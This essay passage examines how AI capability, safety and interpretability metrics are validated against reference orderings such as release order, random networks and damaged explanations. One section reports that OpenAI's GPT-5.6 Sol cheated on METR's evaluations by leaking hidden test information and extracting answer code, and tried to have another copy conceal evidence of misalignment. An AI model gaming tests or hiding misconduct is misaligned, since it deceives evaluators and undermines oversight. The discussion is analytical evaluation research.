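Ho and colleagues also compared the index with time horizons, which METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes as the amount of human work that a model can replace with a 50 percent success rate. They fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60 percent of the models and used the rest for validation. They report an R² of 0.85, so the line accounted for 85 percent of the variation. The median R² for single benchmarks was 0.62. The comparison uses different tasks, which is a strength, but both quantities have risen quickly, and release date alone would probably predict the horizons well too. A more informative test would take pairs that the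 index ranks against release order, such as o1 and GPT-4.5, and check which model has the longer time horizon.

Two other checks concern stability. In 100 random selections of benchmarks, the median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the 0.55 from the full set. In cross-validation, the formula reached an R² of 0.86. These results show that the benchmarks agree with one another, but they don't rule out a shared fault.

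The most useful check addresses the rival explanation that developers train for the tests. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that this can make the index overestimate some models. Ho and colleagues called a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight developers had ever reported a result on it, and estimated capability separately from benchmarks of each kind. The estimates averaged 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for benchmarks, which is two or three months of progress at recent rates. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced a gap as large, with an average p-value of 0.22. With only 9 benchmarks in one group and 10 in the other, the check could have missed a moderate effect. An average over all models also can't show whether the gap is wider for newer ones, and only a widening gap would create a false trend.

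This does not make the index a good measure of speed. When Ho and colleagues simulated progress that never accelerated, their detection method still reported an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average. Release dates can also mislead about speed over short periods. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and, they estimated, performed similarly with a fifth of the compute. A fivefold efficiency gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million times, in a year.

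### Choosing a scoring rule by the calendar

A researcher who trusts release order may be tempted to use it to decide how a metric should work. The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from summer 2026, illustrates this risk.

METR (2026) tested Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent set-up. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The result depends almost entirely on how one scores such attempts:

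| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is 11 hours 59 minutes. The standard rule puts Sol, the newer model, 41 minutes below that, while the other two rules put it far above. Choosing the rule that best reproduces release order would mean rejecting the standard rule for one that either discards the cheating or rewards it. The choice would also be circular, because Sol's place in the release order would have helped select the metric.

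The 41-minute difference is no reason to doubt the standard rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the two models as roughly on par, and the interval for Sol runs from less than half of Opus 4.6's value to more than three times it. The difference is only 6 percent, which is also smaller than the effect of some technical choices. METR (2026) reported in March that fixing a mistake in its statistical model had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and those of earlier models by less. The mistake had made newer models look further ahead of older ones, so a researcher who judged the two versions by how clearly they separated old models from new might have preferred the uncorrected one.

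More data on long tasks would help. METR (2026) says that only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and that it measured how long people needed for only five of those. Discarding Sol's cheating attempts left no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

The scoring rule should follow from what the metric is meant to measure. If that is the ability to do the work as set, an exploit should count as a failure. This can still underestimate the model, which might have solved the task honestly had it tried, and METR thinks that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It used other benchmark results, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That is a reasonable way to judge one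 model, but if the trend is used to estimate Sol's capability, Sol can't then serve as evidence that time horizons follow the trend.

### Safety scores that follow capability

Sol's result mixes a question about conduct into a measure of capability. It is more common for capability to be mixed into a measure of conduct. In *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper, Ren and colleagues tested whether safety benchmarks really measure capability. They combined each model's results on capability benchmarks into a single score, using a standard method that chooses the weights so that the models' scores differ as much as possible. Then they correlated this score with the models' results on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with the capability score, and with training compute as well. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which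 is what the title refers to.

Comparing a safety benchmark with release order can't reveal that it measures only capability. Newer models are generally more capable, so the benchmark's scores will rise with release date and it will pass. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions about stereotypes, tracks reasoning, so it would probably pass for this reason.

A safety benchmark can still be valid if it correlates highly with capability, because a model that understands instructions better may do less accidental harm. Removing capability by partial correlation would then remove some of the safety too. A cleaner discriminant test would compare models of similar capability that had different amounts of safety training. Unlike a benchmark that follows only capability, one that measures safety should give these models different scores.

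Release dates do not order models by safety, so it is also unclear which way a valid safety metric should move with them. Developers have reasons to make each model safer than the last, but Sol was among the newest models when it set METR's record for detected cheating. A metric based on detected misconduct might also improve from one release to the next because the models had become better at hiding it. METR says that it could become more concerned about catastrophic misalignment if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. The incidents that OpenAI reported to METR included attempts by Sol to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misalignment.

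### Order inside one family

Release order is a better reference within one developer's product line, where the models have similar purposes and the developer intends each to replace the last. Epoch AI's table includes six Claude Opus models, from Opus 4 in May 2025 to Opus 4.8 in May 2026, and the index ranks all six in release order. Among OpenAI's main models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the index reverses only GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

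Putting these 11 models in one list does little to reduce agreement with release order, since both developers are near the frontier. Adding DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which came out in April 2026, creates seven pairs that contradict release order, because seven of the 11 models are older but score higher than its 149.7. A good capability metric should produce reversals like these when one developer is behind another, so perfect agreement with release order across all developers would be suspicious.

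Comparisons across developers also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a benchmark that includes images. Some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A different mix of coding and image tasks could change which developer's model ranks higher, but it should matter less when comparing two successive Claude models with similar strengths.

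Even within a product line, models released at different times differ in nearly everything that changes with the date. Models released together as a family avoid this problem. OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano on the same day, and they score 150.0, 145.8 and 140.9 on the index. Their release dates can't be used to rank them, but OpenAI describes mini as smaller than the flagship and nano as the smallest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) likewise introduces Sol as the flagship of a family with two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. When the smaller models come out slightly later, release order ranks them incorrectly. GPT-5.4 mini came out 12 days after GPT-5.4 and scores seven points lower.

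Ho and colleagues used families in this way to study how capability depends on compute. Within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, the algorithms and training data were the same, and they fitted

C = k log F + b

where F is training compute and b reflects the quality of the algorithms. The slope k was 0.18 for the first generation, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. At the average of 0.168, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units, or roughly eight months of progress at the frontier. The index therefore rises with compute even when the training recipe stays the same, which newer post-training methods can't explain. There were only four models in each family, however, and a metric of memorised facts would probably rise with size as well.

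### Known family trees

Developers often build a model by training an existing one further, and they usually say which one they started from. These records form a family tree in which every parent must be older than its children. The tree is a suitable reference for metrics meant to measure how closely models are related, which matters when tracing the origin of an undocumented model.

Two methods from 2024 try to recover such trees. PhyloLM, by Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, borrows a measure of genetic distance from biology. It gives models the same pieces of text to continue, calculates how similar their continuations are, and builds a tree from the distances. MoTHer, by Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, compares the models' weights instead. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a parent and its child stay close together. Distance is the same in both directions, so to tell which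 model is the parent, MoTHer uses a statistic of extreme weights that tends to move one way during a given stage of training. Such steady drift can make an interpretability metric look valid when it isn't, but it is useful here because the goal is to recover the order of training itself.

Both methods recovered much of the known structure in their tests, but a metric could do that without measuring descent. Models from one developer share training data and style, so a metric that responded only to these similarities would still group many relatives correctly. The informative cases are models that descend from one family but resemble another in style. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, for example, started from a Qwen model by Alibaba and then learned from text that DeepSeek-R1 had written. A metric of descent should place it with Qwen. If a method that compares outputs placed it with DeepSeek-R1,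 the method would be measuring similarity of behaviour rather than descent, though it would still be useful for detecting that one model has learned from another. Comparing weights avoids this confusion, but the weights of most leading models are not available.

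## Trained models against random ones

The shortest reference ordering has two items, a trained network and a copy of it with random weights. A metric that detects learned structure should give the trained network the higher score. Hardly any other ordering is as certain, and the copy is very easy to make. But a metric that produces random scores will order the pair correctly half the time, so the order alone is weak evidence. The random network's score is often more informative, because it shows how high a score the metric can give a network that has learned nothing.

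### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that mattered most to a classifier's decision. Even a convincing map, such as one that traces the outline of a dog, may not depend on the classifier, because an edge detector would draw the same outline without it. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed randomising the classifier's weights to test whether a method's map depends on them. If the map stays the same, it can't be showing what the classifier learned. For a linear function, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, a gradient-based explanation of the output is the pair (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation.

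One test compared a trained network's saliency maps with those produced after randomising its weights, first all at once, then layer by layer in a cascade, and then one layer at a time with the others intact. A second test compared the maps with those of a network trained on shuffled labels. According to a review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps did not depend on the weights or the training data, although both had done well on other metrics.

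Later studies made these verdicts less clear. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the result depends on how one randomises the weights. For one method, the rank correlation between the maps before and after randomisation fell almost to zero once the last layer was random and stayed there for the rest of the cascade. The result also depends on the similarity measure. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which still uses the cascade as a routine check, found more similarity between the same maps with Pearson correlation than with rank correlation.

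*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reversed the verdict that Guided Backpropagation fails the test by changing the images. Each image contained two objects, such as a shape and a digit. One network learned to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that each network needed, and its maps looked clearly different from those of a random network, so it passed. Ordinary backpropagation also passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer either method. On a photograph of a single object, a correct map and an edge map may cover much the same pixels, so similar maps from trained and random networks don't prove that a method ignores the weights.

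### Control tasks for probes

A probe can score well because the activations contain the property, or because the probe is powerful enough to learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, separated these explanations by randomising the labels instead of the network. In their main example, a probe predicts each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag from the same set of 45, and the word kept that tag wherever it appeared. Grammar is no help with such labels, so the probe has to memorise them. They defined

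selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and found large differences between probes that looked equally good:

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe can memorise almost any labelling, so its score of 97.3 percent is weak evidence about ELMo. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the same kind of probe scored 92.3 percent with the real answers and 93.0 percent with the random ones.

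Ranking by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change the order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify words more easily from the first layer, which helps them memorise. Comparing accuracy alone could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about which layer represents grammar better.

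The control task has its own faults. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in the control task. The ideal model for the control task simply memorises each word's tag, which makes the control an odd comparison for a task that depends on context. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy comes only from the probe. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48 percent on random tags, which would have made it the least selective probe in the study, but another comparison in the paper suggested the opposite. If word identity is easy to read from the activations, random tags are easier to learn, and part of the control accuracy comes from the activations.

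*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. A probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule requires more bits, and Voita and Titov argue that this removes the need to tune the probe's size.

Selectivity is still a standard baseline in surveys such as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), and researchers now adapt it to test particular alternative explanations. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will help the model when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The study therefore shuffled the labels among states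 at the same position and retrained the probes. All 50 real probes had a higher AUROC than these controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, which position can't explain.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to SAEs. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made several versions of each that differ in their weights and embeddings (the vectors that represent each token when it enters the model).

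| Version | Weights | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Re-randomised | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained ones | Random in the same way |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained ones | Trained |
| Noise control | Trained | A new random vector each time a token appears |

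They trained new SAEs on every version with 100 million tokens of text. They then sampled 100 features from each SAE and used a Llama model to describe them and to run the fuzzing test with highlighted words. In the largest Pythia model, the AUROC curves for the trained version and the random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Reconstruction measures followed the same broad pattern, with the random versions closer to the trained model than to the control. The results were similar with other SAE sizes and, on two of the models, with ten times as much SAE training text.

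The smallest Pythia models were an exception to this overlap. Their random versions scored relatively low, though the gap narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work in which trained one-layer language models and trained transformers that play board games clearly did better than random ones.

The noise control helps to identify what the score depends on. It keeps all the trained weights but gives a token no consistent vector, whereas the random versions have untrained layers but always give a token the same vector. High scores went with consistent token vectors, whether or not the network had been trained. For example, one feature in layer 20 of a fully random network responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. A feature from an untrained network responded to "trainers" whether the word meant people or shoes.

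It isn't obvious that a high score for such features is a mistake. Heap and colleagues give a simple argument for why a random network might contain them. Suppose the input is x = Dz + noise, where z is a list of features with only a few active at once and D holds their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the same few features in z are active, so an SAE could recover real features of the text from an untrained network. The paper's earlier title, *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, fits this interpretation better than its current title.

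Another possibility is that random networks create the appearance of sparse features. Heap and colleagues passed structured data and pure Gaussian noise through a small random network. SAEs could represent the structured data with far fewer active features than the noise beforehand, but the difference was much smaller afterwards. Features found in the noise would be artefacts, since the noise contained none. They don't claim to know which effect matters more in transformers.

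Whether the auto-interpretability score failed therefore depends on what it is supposed to measure. If it is supposed to measure how well somebody can predict a feature's activity from a description, then a feature described as "fires on Stark" is highly interpretable, and there is no reason to expect a random network to score low. In that case, the test has no valid reference ordering. If the score is supposed to detect concepts or computations that the model learned, the reference ordering is valid and the score fails on the larger models. Papers that use the score to argue that SAEs reveal how a model works rely on this second interpretation.

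Heap and colleagues found a measurement that did distinguish trained models from random ones. For each feature, they took the share p of its total activation that falls on each distinct token and computed the entropy, −Σ p log p. A feature that fires on only one token scores zero. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models, as expected if later layers hold more abstract features, and stayed low in the random ones. High entropy alone doesn't show that features are abstract, because the noise control had high entropy in every layer. Only the trained model had many features that both responded to a variety of tokens and matched their descriptions. They describe this analysis as preliminary, and the feature-by-feature version covers only the largest Pythia model.

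### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. They began with artificial data, using 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features and building each data point from about 20 of them. Then they trained four types of SAE with the correct number of features and sparsity. They counted a true feature as recovered if some SAE feature had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

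When all features were equally common, three of the four types of sparse autoencoder explained about 67 percent of the variance in the data but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of the most widely used types, found 3 of the 3,200. TopK, which fixes the number of active features for each input, recovered 99.9 percent. In a more realistic version, where some features were thousands of times more common than others, all four types explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common ones.

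The low percentages count every feature equally. In this experiment, the most common 8 percent of features account for about 55 percent of all activity, so an SAE that finds only those features covers more of the activity than its recovery percentage suggests. Explained variance is still a poor measure of feature recovery, because SAEs that recovered 43 percent and 8 percent of features had the same score.

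On another artificial dataset, SynthSAEBench, explained variance did much better. Korznikov and colleagues tested the four types at two sparsity levels and measured recovery as the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest match. They emphasise that recovery was low for most types even when explained variance was high, but in their table, explained variance correctly orders 27 of the 28 pairs of SAEs by recovery. The BatchTopK SAE that explained 80 percent of the variance had a recovery score of only 0.32, so explained variance can rank SAEs well and still be a bad guide to how much each one has recovered.

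Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues used partly random SAEs as the reference. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder holds the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. They made two baselines by freezing either the encoder or the decoder at random values and training everything else on 500 million tokens. In a third baseline, the soft-frozen decoder, training could change the decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

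They applied four kinds of metric: explained variance, auto-interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. Sparse probing picks the single feature that best separates two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how accurately it classifies new ones. Causal editing replaces, for example, some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer about the language Parisians speak as French. The score averages success at changing the first answer and preserving the second.

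The summary of the paper reports that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. No single baseline achieved all of these. The results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B show where the numbers come from:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
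|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The 0.69 came from the frozen decoder, which did badly at causal editing, and the 0.73 came from the soft-frozen decoder, which was weaker at probing. The soft-frozen SAE averaged 0.88 on interpretability in the detailed results, but only about 30 percent of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7 on that test, where guessing gives 0.5.

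These differences make sense given what each baseline still learns. Auto-interpretability and sparse probing use only the features' activations, which the encoder determines. Freezing the decoder leaves the encoder free to learn useful activations, so high scores on these metrics are unsurprising. The frozen encoder is a fairer control for both metrics, and it scored lower on each. Causal editing also uses the decoder's directions, and the frozen decoder did worst of the three on it. Still, the frozen encoder scored 0.638 on probing, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such scores to the size of the dictionary, since a few of its 73,728 features will match almost any concept by chance.

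The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point d₀ can be written as

d = 0.8d₀ + 0.6u

where u is any direction at right angles to d₀. Training can therefore give every feature a cosine of 0.6 with a direction of its choice, whereas two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary true feature has a negligible chance, below 10⁻³¹⁵, of lying within 0.8 of any random starting direction. That is correct, but it doesn't rule out a partial match that is good enough for editing.

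They also tried stricter limits, and causal editing still scored 0.681 at 0.95, where the learned part can be at most 0.31. They take this stability as a sign that the metric doesn't require meaningful directions. However, the score dropped to 0.562 with the same kind of random start and no movement. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, since it would preserve every fact and change none. Most of the advantage over doing nothing therefore seems to come from the small learned part, which suggests that the causal editing score does respond to learning.

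The tables also cover another layer of Gemma, a layer of Llama-3-8B and a second SAE type, which gives 30 comparisons between a trained SAE and a baseline. The trained SAE had the higher average in all 30 on explained variance and on sparse probing, and in 28 on causal editing. With three training seeds each, the difference was statistically significant in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 on sparse probing and 20 on causal editing. Outside the middle layer of Gemma, every causal editing score was between 0.48 and 0.54, so the trained SAEs there hardly improved on doing nothing, and we can't learn much about the baselines from the comparison.

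The metrics mostly score trained SAEs above random ones, as they should. Korznikov and colleagues object that the gap is small, because they expected trained SAEs to win by a wide margin. None of these metrics is a calibrated scale, so a small gap in score doesn't necessarily mean a small difference in what the metric is meant to measure. But it does limit what people can conclude from small improvements. If replacing all the decoder's directions with random ones lowers the sparse probing score by only 0.03, a gain of 0.01 doesn't show that a new SAE design finds better features. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the three baselines alongside any new design and comparing the gaps metric by metric. SAEBench, the benchmark suite that supplied several of their metrics, also includes a comparison with a random model.

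### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has a similar problem, since saliency maps, probes, SAEs and circuit analyses have all produced plausible explanations of random networks.

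The paper's proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher chooses a set of questions about the network, a class of possible explanations and a way to measure error. If q is a question, S_e(q) the answer that explanation e gives, and D the error measure, the explanation's quality is its average error:

L(e) = E[D(true answer to q, S_e(q))]

For a probe, the questions ask for the label of each input, the possible explanations are linear classifiers, and the error is the share of wrong labels. Like any estimate, the result needs a margin of error and a comparison with a stated alternative. The simplest alternative is that a random network would have done as well. To test it, the researcher applies the whole method to B random networks and computes

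p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

The paper tried this on BERT, a small language model, with probes that predict whether a film review is positive. Probes on every layer of the trained model scored well above chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random copies. A random network still passes on a lot of information about which words a review contains, and that may be enough to classify many reviews. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. This suggests that the other layers add little that a linear probe could not have read from the input. The paper warns against concluding that those layers lack grammatical information.

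A third experiment shows how the choice of random network changes what the comparison measures. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a Pythia model's activations, and the random copies of the model kept its trained embeddings. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which random layers reduced to about 0.38 by the end of the network. The trained layers did slightly better than random ones, and by the last layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations. A modest difference can be extremely significant if random networks vary little. If the embeddings had also been randomized, the whole model would have looked responsible for this knowledge, when the later layers contributed only part of it.

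Dead salmon artefacts can remain after a test against fully random networks, although the paper claims that none can. At a threshold of 0.05, up to one in 20 artefacts will still pass on average. Testing many layers makes at least one false finding more likely, which is the multiple-comparisons problem that the original salmon study demonstrated. With 100 random copies, p can't fall below 1/101, or 0.0099. A Bonferroni correction for 12 layers requires p to be about 0.004 or less, which takes at least 239 copies. For large models, that requires a lot of compute if every copy needs a new SAE, but little for probes on stored activations.

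### What a pass leaves open

Under the dead salmon argument, beating a random control is not enough, because several incompatible explanations may all do so. The paper's example is a tiny network with an input X that is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. In one explanation the output comes from A alone, and in another it comes from B alone. Both predict the output correctly for every input, and both would look far better than explanations of a random network. To tell them apart, the researcher has to intervene. If X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the output becomes 1, which the explanation based on B fails to predict. Only the explanation that includes both units passes both this test and the same test on B.

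Metrics have the same problem, because a metric can separate trained networks from random ones by responding to something else that training changes, such as the size of the weights. Heap and colleagues found that, on some measurements, the trained model differed more from its step 0 version than from the re-randomised versions, probably because only the re-randomised versions kept the trained weights' overall size. A metric that responded only to weight size could pass against step 0 but would fail against a re-randomised copy with weights of the same size.

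Matching the random network more closely to the trained one rules out such rival explanations one at a time. It can't rule out explanations based on something training itself produces, such as fluency or general capability. That requires comparing two trained networks that learned different things, like the science-trained and web-trained models in Yagoubi and colleagues' competition, or the two networks of which one named the shape in an image and the other named the digit.

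## Explanations whose quality is known by construction

Randomising a network usually destroys all of its learning at once. Researchers can get a finer reference ordering by keeping the model fixed and damaging copies of an explanation by known, increasing amounts. They then check whether the metric scores the original explanation above the damaged copies.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested six metrics this way. The models they explained make predictions from tabular data, and each explanation is a set of curves, one per input variable. A curve might show how a wine's predicted quality changes with its alcohol content. Two of their four explanation methods, partial dependence plots (PDP) and accumulated local effects, produce such curves directly. The other two, SHAP and LIME, estimate each variable's contribution to a single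 prediction, so Selbæk and Hammer averaged the contributions over cases with similar values of the variable to get a curve.

### Damaging a curve by degrees

Suppose v_k is the height of a curve at its k-th point and s is the standard deviation of the heights. The noisy copies have heights

v_k + ζ_k, where ζ_k is random with mean 0 and standard deviation σs

for σ = 0.5, 1 and 2. Scaling the noise by s damages large and small effects in proportion. Another copy keeps the heights but shuffles them among the points. If the heights were −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the shuffled curve might run 1, −2, 2, 0, −1. The effects are as large as before, but they no longer belong to the right values of the variable.

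The experiment used 13 real datasets, four types of model, 20 splits of each dataset and the four explanation methods, giving 4,160 comparisons at each level of damage. The table shows how often each metric ranked the intact explanation above the damaged one, where 0.5 is chance.

| Metric | What it measures | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | Shuffled | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Whether replacing variables changes the output in line with their stated importance | 0.940 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.998 | 0.980 |
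| Selbæk and Hammer's own | How well the curves, added together, predict the model's output on new data | 0.932 | 0.962 | 0.981 | 0.995 | 0.967 |
| Max-sensitivity | How much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly | 0.957 | 0.959 | 0.961 | 0.956 | 0.958 |
| Infidelity | Squared error when the explanation predicts the effect of small input changes | 0.757 | 0.887 | 0.962 | 0.347 | 0.738 |
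| Sparseness | How unevenly importance is spread (Gini index) | 0.368 | 0.361 | 0.364 | 0.291 | 0.346 |
| Complexity | How widely importance is spread (entropy) | 0.341 | 0.333 | 0.338 | 0.283 | 0.324 |

Selbæk and Hammer don't claim that their metric is the best. It beat faithfulness correlation on only 3 of the 13 datasets, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.371).

They damaged the explanations instead of adding noise to the data because noisy data would change what the correct explanation is. The reference ordering would then be only an estimate, and a metric could score worse for ranking the explanations correctly.

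They describe the copies as a ladder with the shuffled curve at the bottom, but its place there is debatable. Shuffling produces a smaller average squared error at the curve's points (2s²) than noise with σ = 2 (4s²), though the noisy curve still has a correlation of about 0.45 with the original, compared with about zero for the shuffled curve. The order of these two copies doesn't affect the results, since every comparison in the table involves the intact explanation.

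### Why some metrics passed and others failed

Complexity and sparseness both give better scores to explanations that concentrate importance on a few variables. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that noise tends to concentrate importance on an arbitrary variable, which improves both scores. Neither metric is meant to measure faithfulness, so the ladder isn't a fair reference ordering for them. It does show that a better complexity score isn't evidence of a more accurate explanation.

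Infidelity is supposed to measure accuracy, yet it usually gave the shuffled explanation the better score. Selbæk and Hammer explain that it mostly tests the size of the effects, which shuffling preserves. That would account for a result near 0.5, but not for 0.347. A simple case suggests what else may be happening. Let a model's output be bx, where x has mean 0 and variance 1 in the data, and let φ be the contribution that the explanation gives to x. If x changes by a small amount δ, the output changes by bδ, and infidelity compares this with φδ. The squared difference is δ²(b − φ)². Contributions average zero because the curves are centred, so the average squared difference is

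E[δ²] × (b² + E[φ²])

This depends on the size of the contributions, but not on whether they belong to the right values of x. Noise makes them larger, which worsens the score. Shuffling makes them slightly smaller between the curve's points, because a straight line between two unrelated heights, such as 1 and −1, passes close to zero. The shuffled curve therefore scores a little better than the correct one. Selbæk and Hammer did not test this account, and their models are not linear. If it is right, part of the problem is that infidelity was computed with contributions instead of the slopes it requires. With the slope b in place of φ, the error would be zero for a correct explanation and larger for a shuffled one.

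Max-sensitivity, by contrast, passed without measuring faithfulness, since it never compares the explanation with the model's output. Noise and shuffling both make curves jagged, so the explanation jumps when the input changes slightly, and the metric detects the jumps. That may also be why its result is about 0.96 at every level of damage. A smooth curve that was completely wrong would get a good score. It would be useful to add a test that turns every curve upside down, which reverses all the effects without changing their size, smoothness or concentration. The flipped explanation would get the same max-sensitivity score as the original, but its faithfulness correlation should be much lower.

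The test is also connected to some of the metrics. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that three of the six use contributions derived from the damaged curves, and that damaging the contributions before turning them into curves might have ranked the metrics differently. Their own metric is especially close to the test because it adds up the curves to make a prediction, so independent noise in the curves increases its squared error on average. They had already confirmed that it reacts to the same damage, as its R² fell from 0.702 to −0.654 when they shuffled the PDP curves. Always predicting the average would give an R² of 0.

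Even that basic check can catch a bad metric. The SHAP contributions for a case i add up to S_i = f(x_i) − f̄, the difference between the model's output for that case and its average output. Someone might score SHAP by predicting the output for a new case from nearby cases, with weights w_i that add up to 1:

f̄ + Σ w_i S_i = Σ w_i f(x_i)

The individual contributions no longer appear on the right-hand side. Redistributing them at random among the variables would not change the score, so this metric can't measure the quality of the explanation.

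### Perfect explanations and disturbed models

Another approach is to start with an explanation that ought to be perfect. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, trained decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions about single inputs. Anyone can follow the path and see which inputs the tree used. Here the inputs were the pixels of simple images of circles, squares and crosses, and the tree predicted a number that depended on how many of each there were. For 2,000 test images, the researchers marked the pixels on the tree's path and weighted them by how much each question had helped to sort the training examples. They then applied four metrics:

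| Metric | Value for a perfect explanation | Black backgrounds | Textured backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.787 | 0.298 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.775 | 0.487 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.219 | 0.233 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 8.63 × 10⁷ |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that the metrics aren't reliable enough for real use. Their results show that none of the metrics is a calibrated scale, but on the tabular data, faithfulness correlation still mostly ranked explanations correctly. Selbæk and Hammer cite the study as evidence that the metrics rank explanations badly, which it doesn't show.

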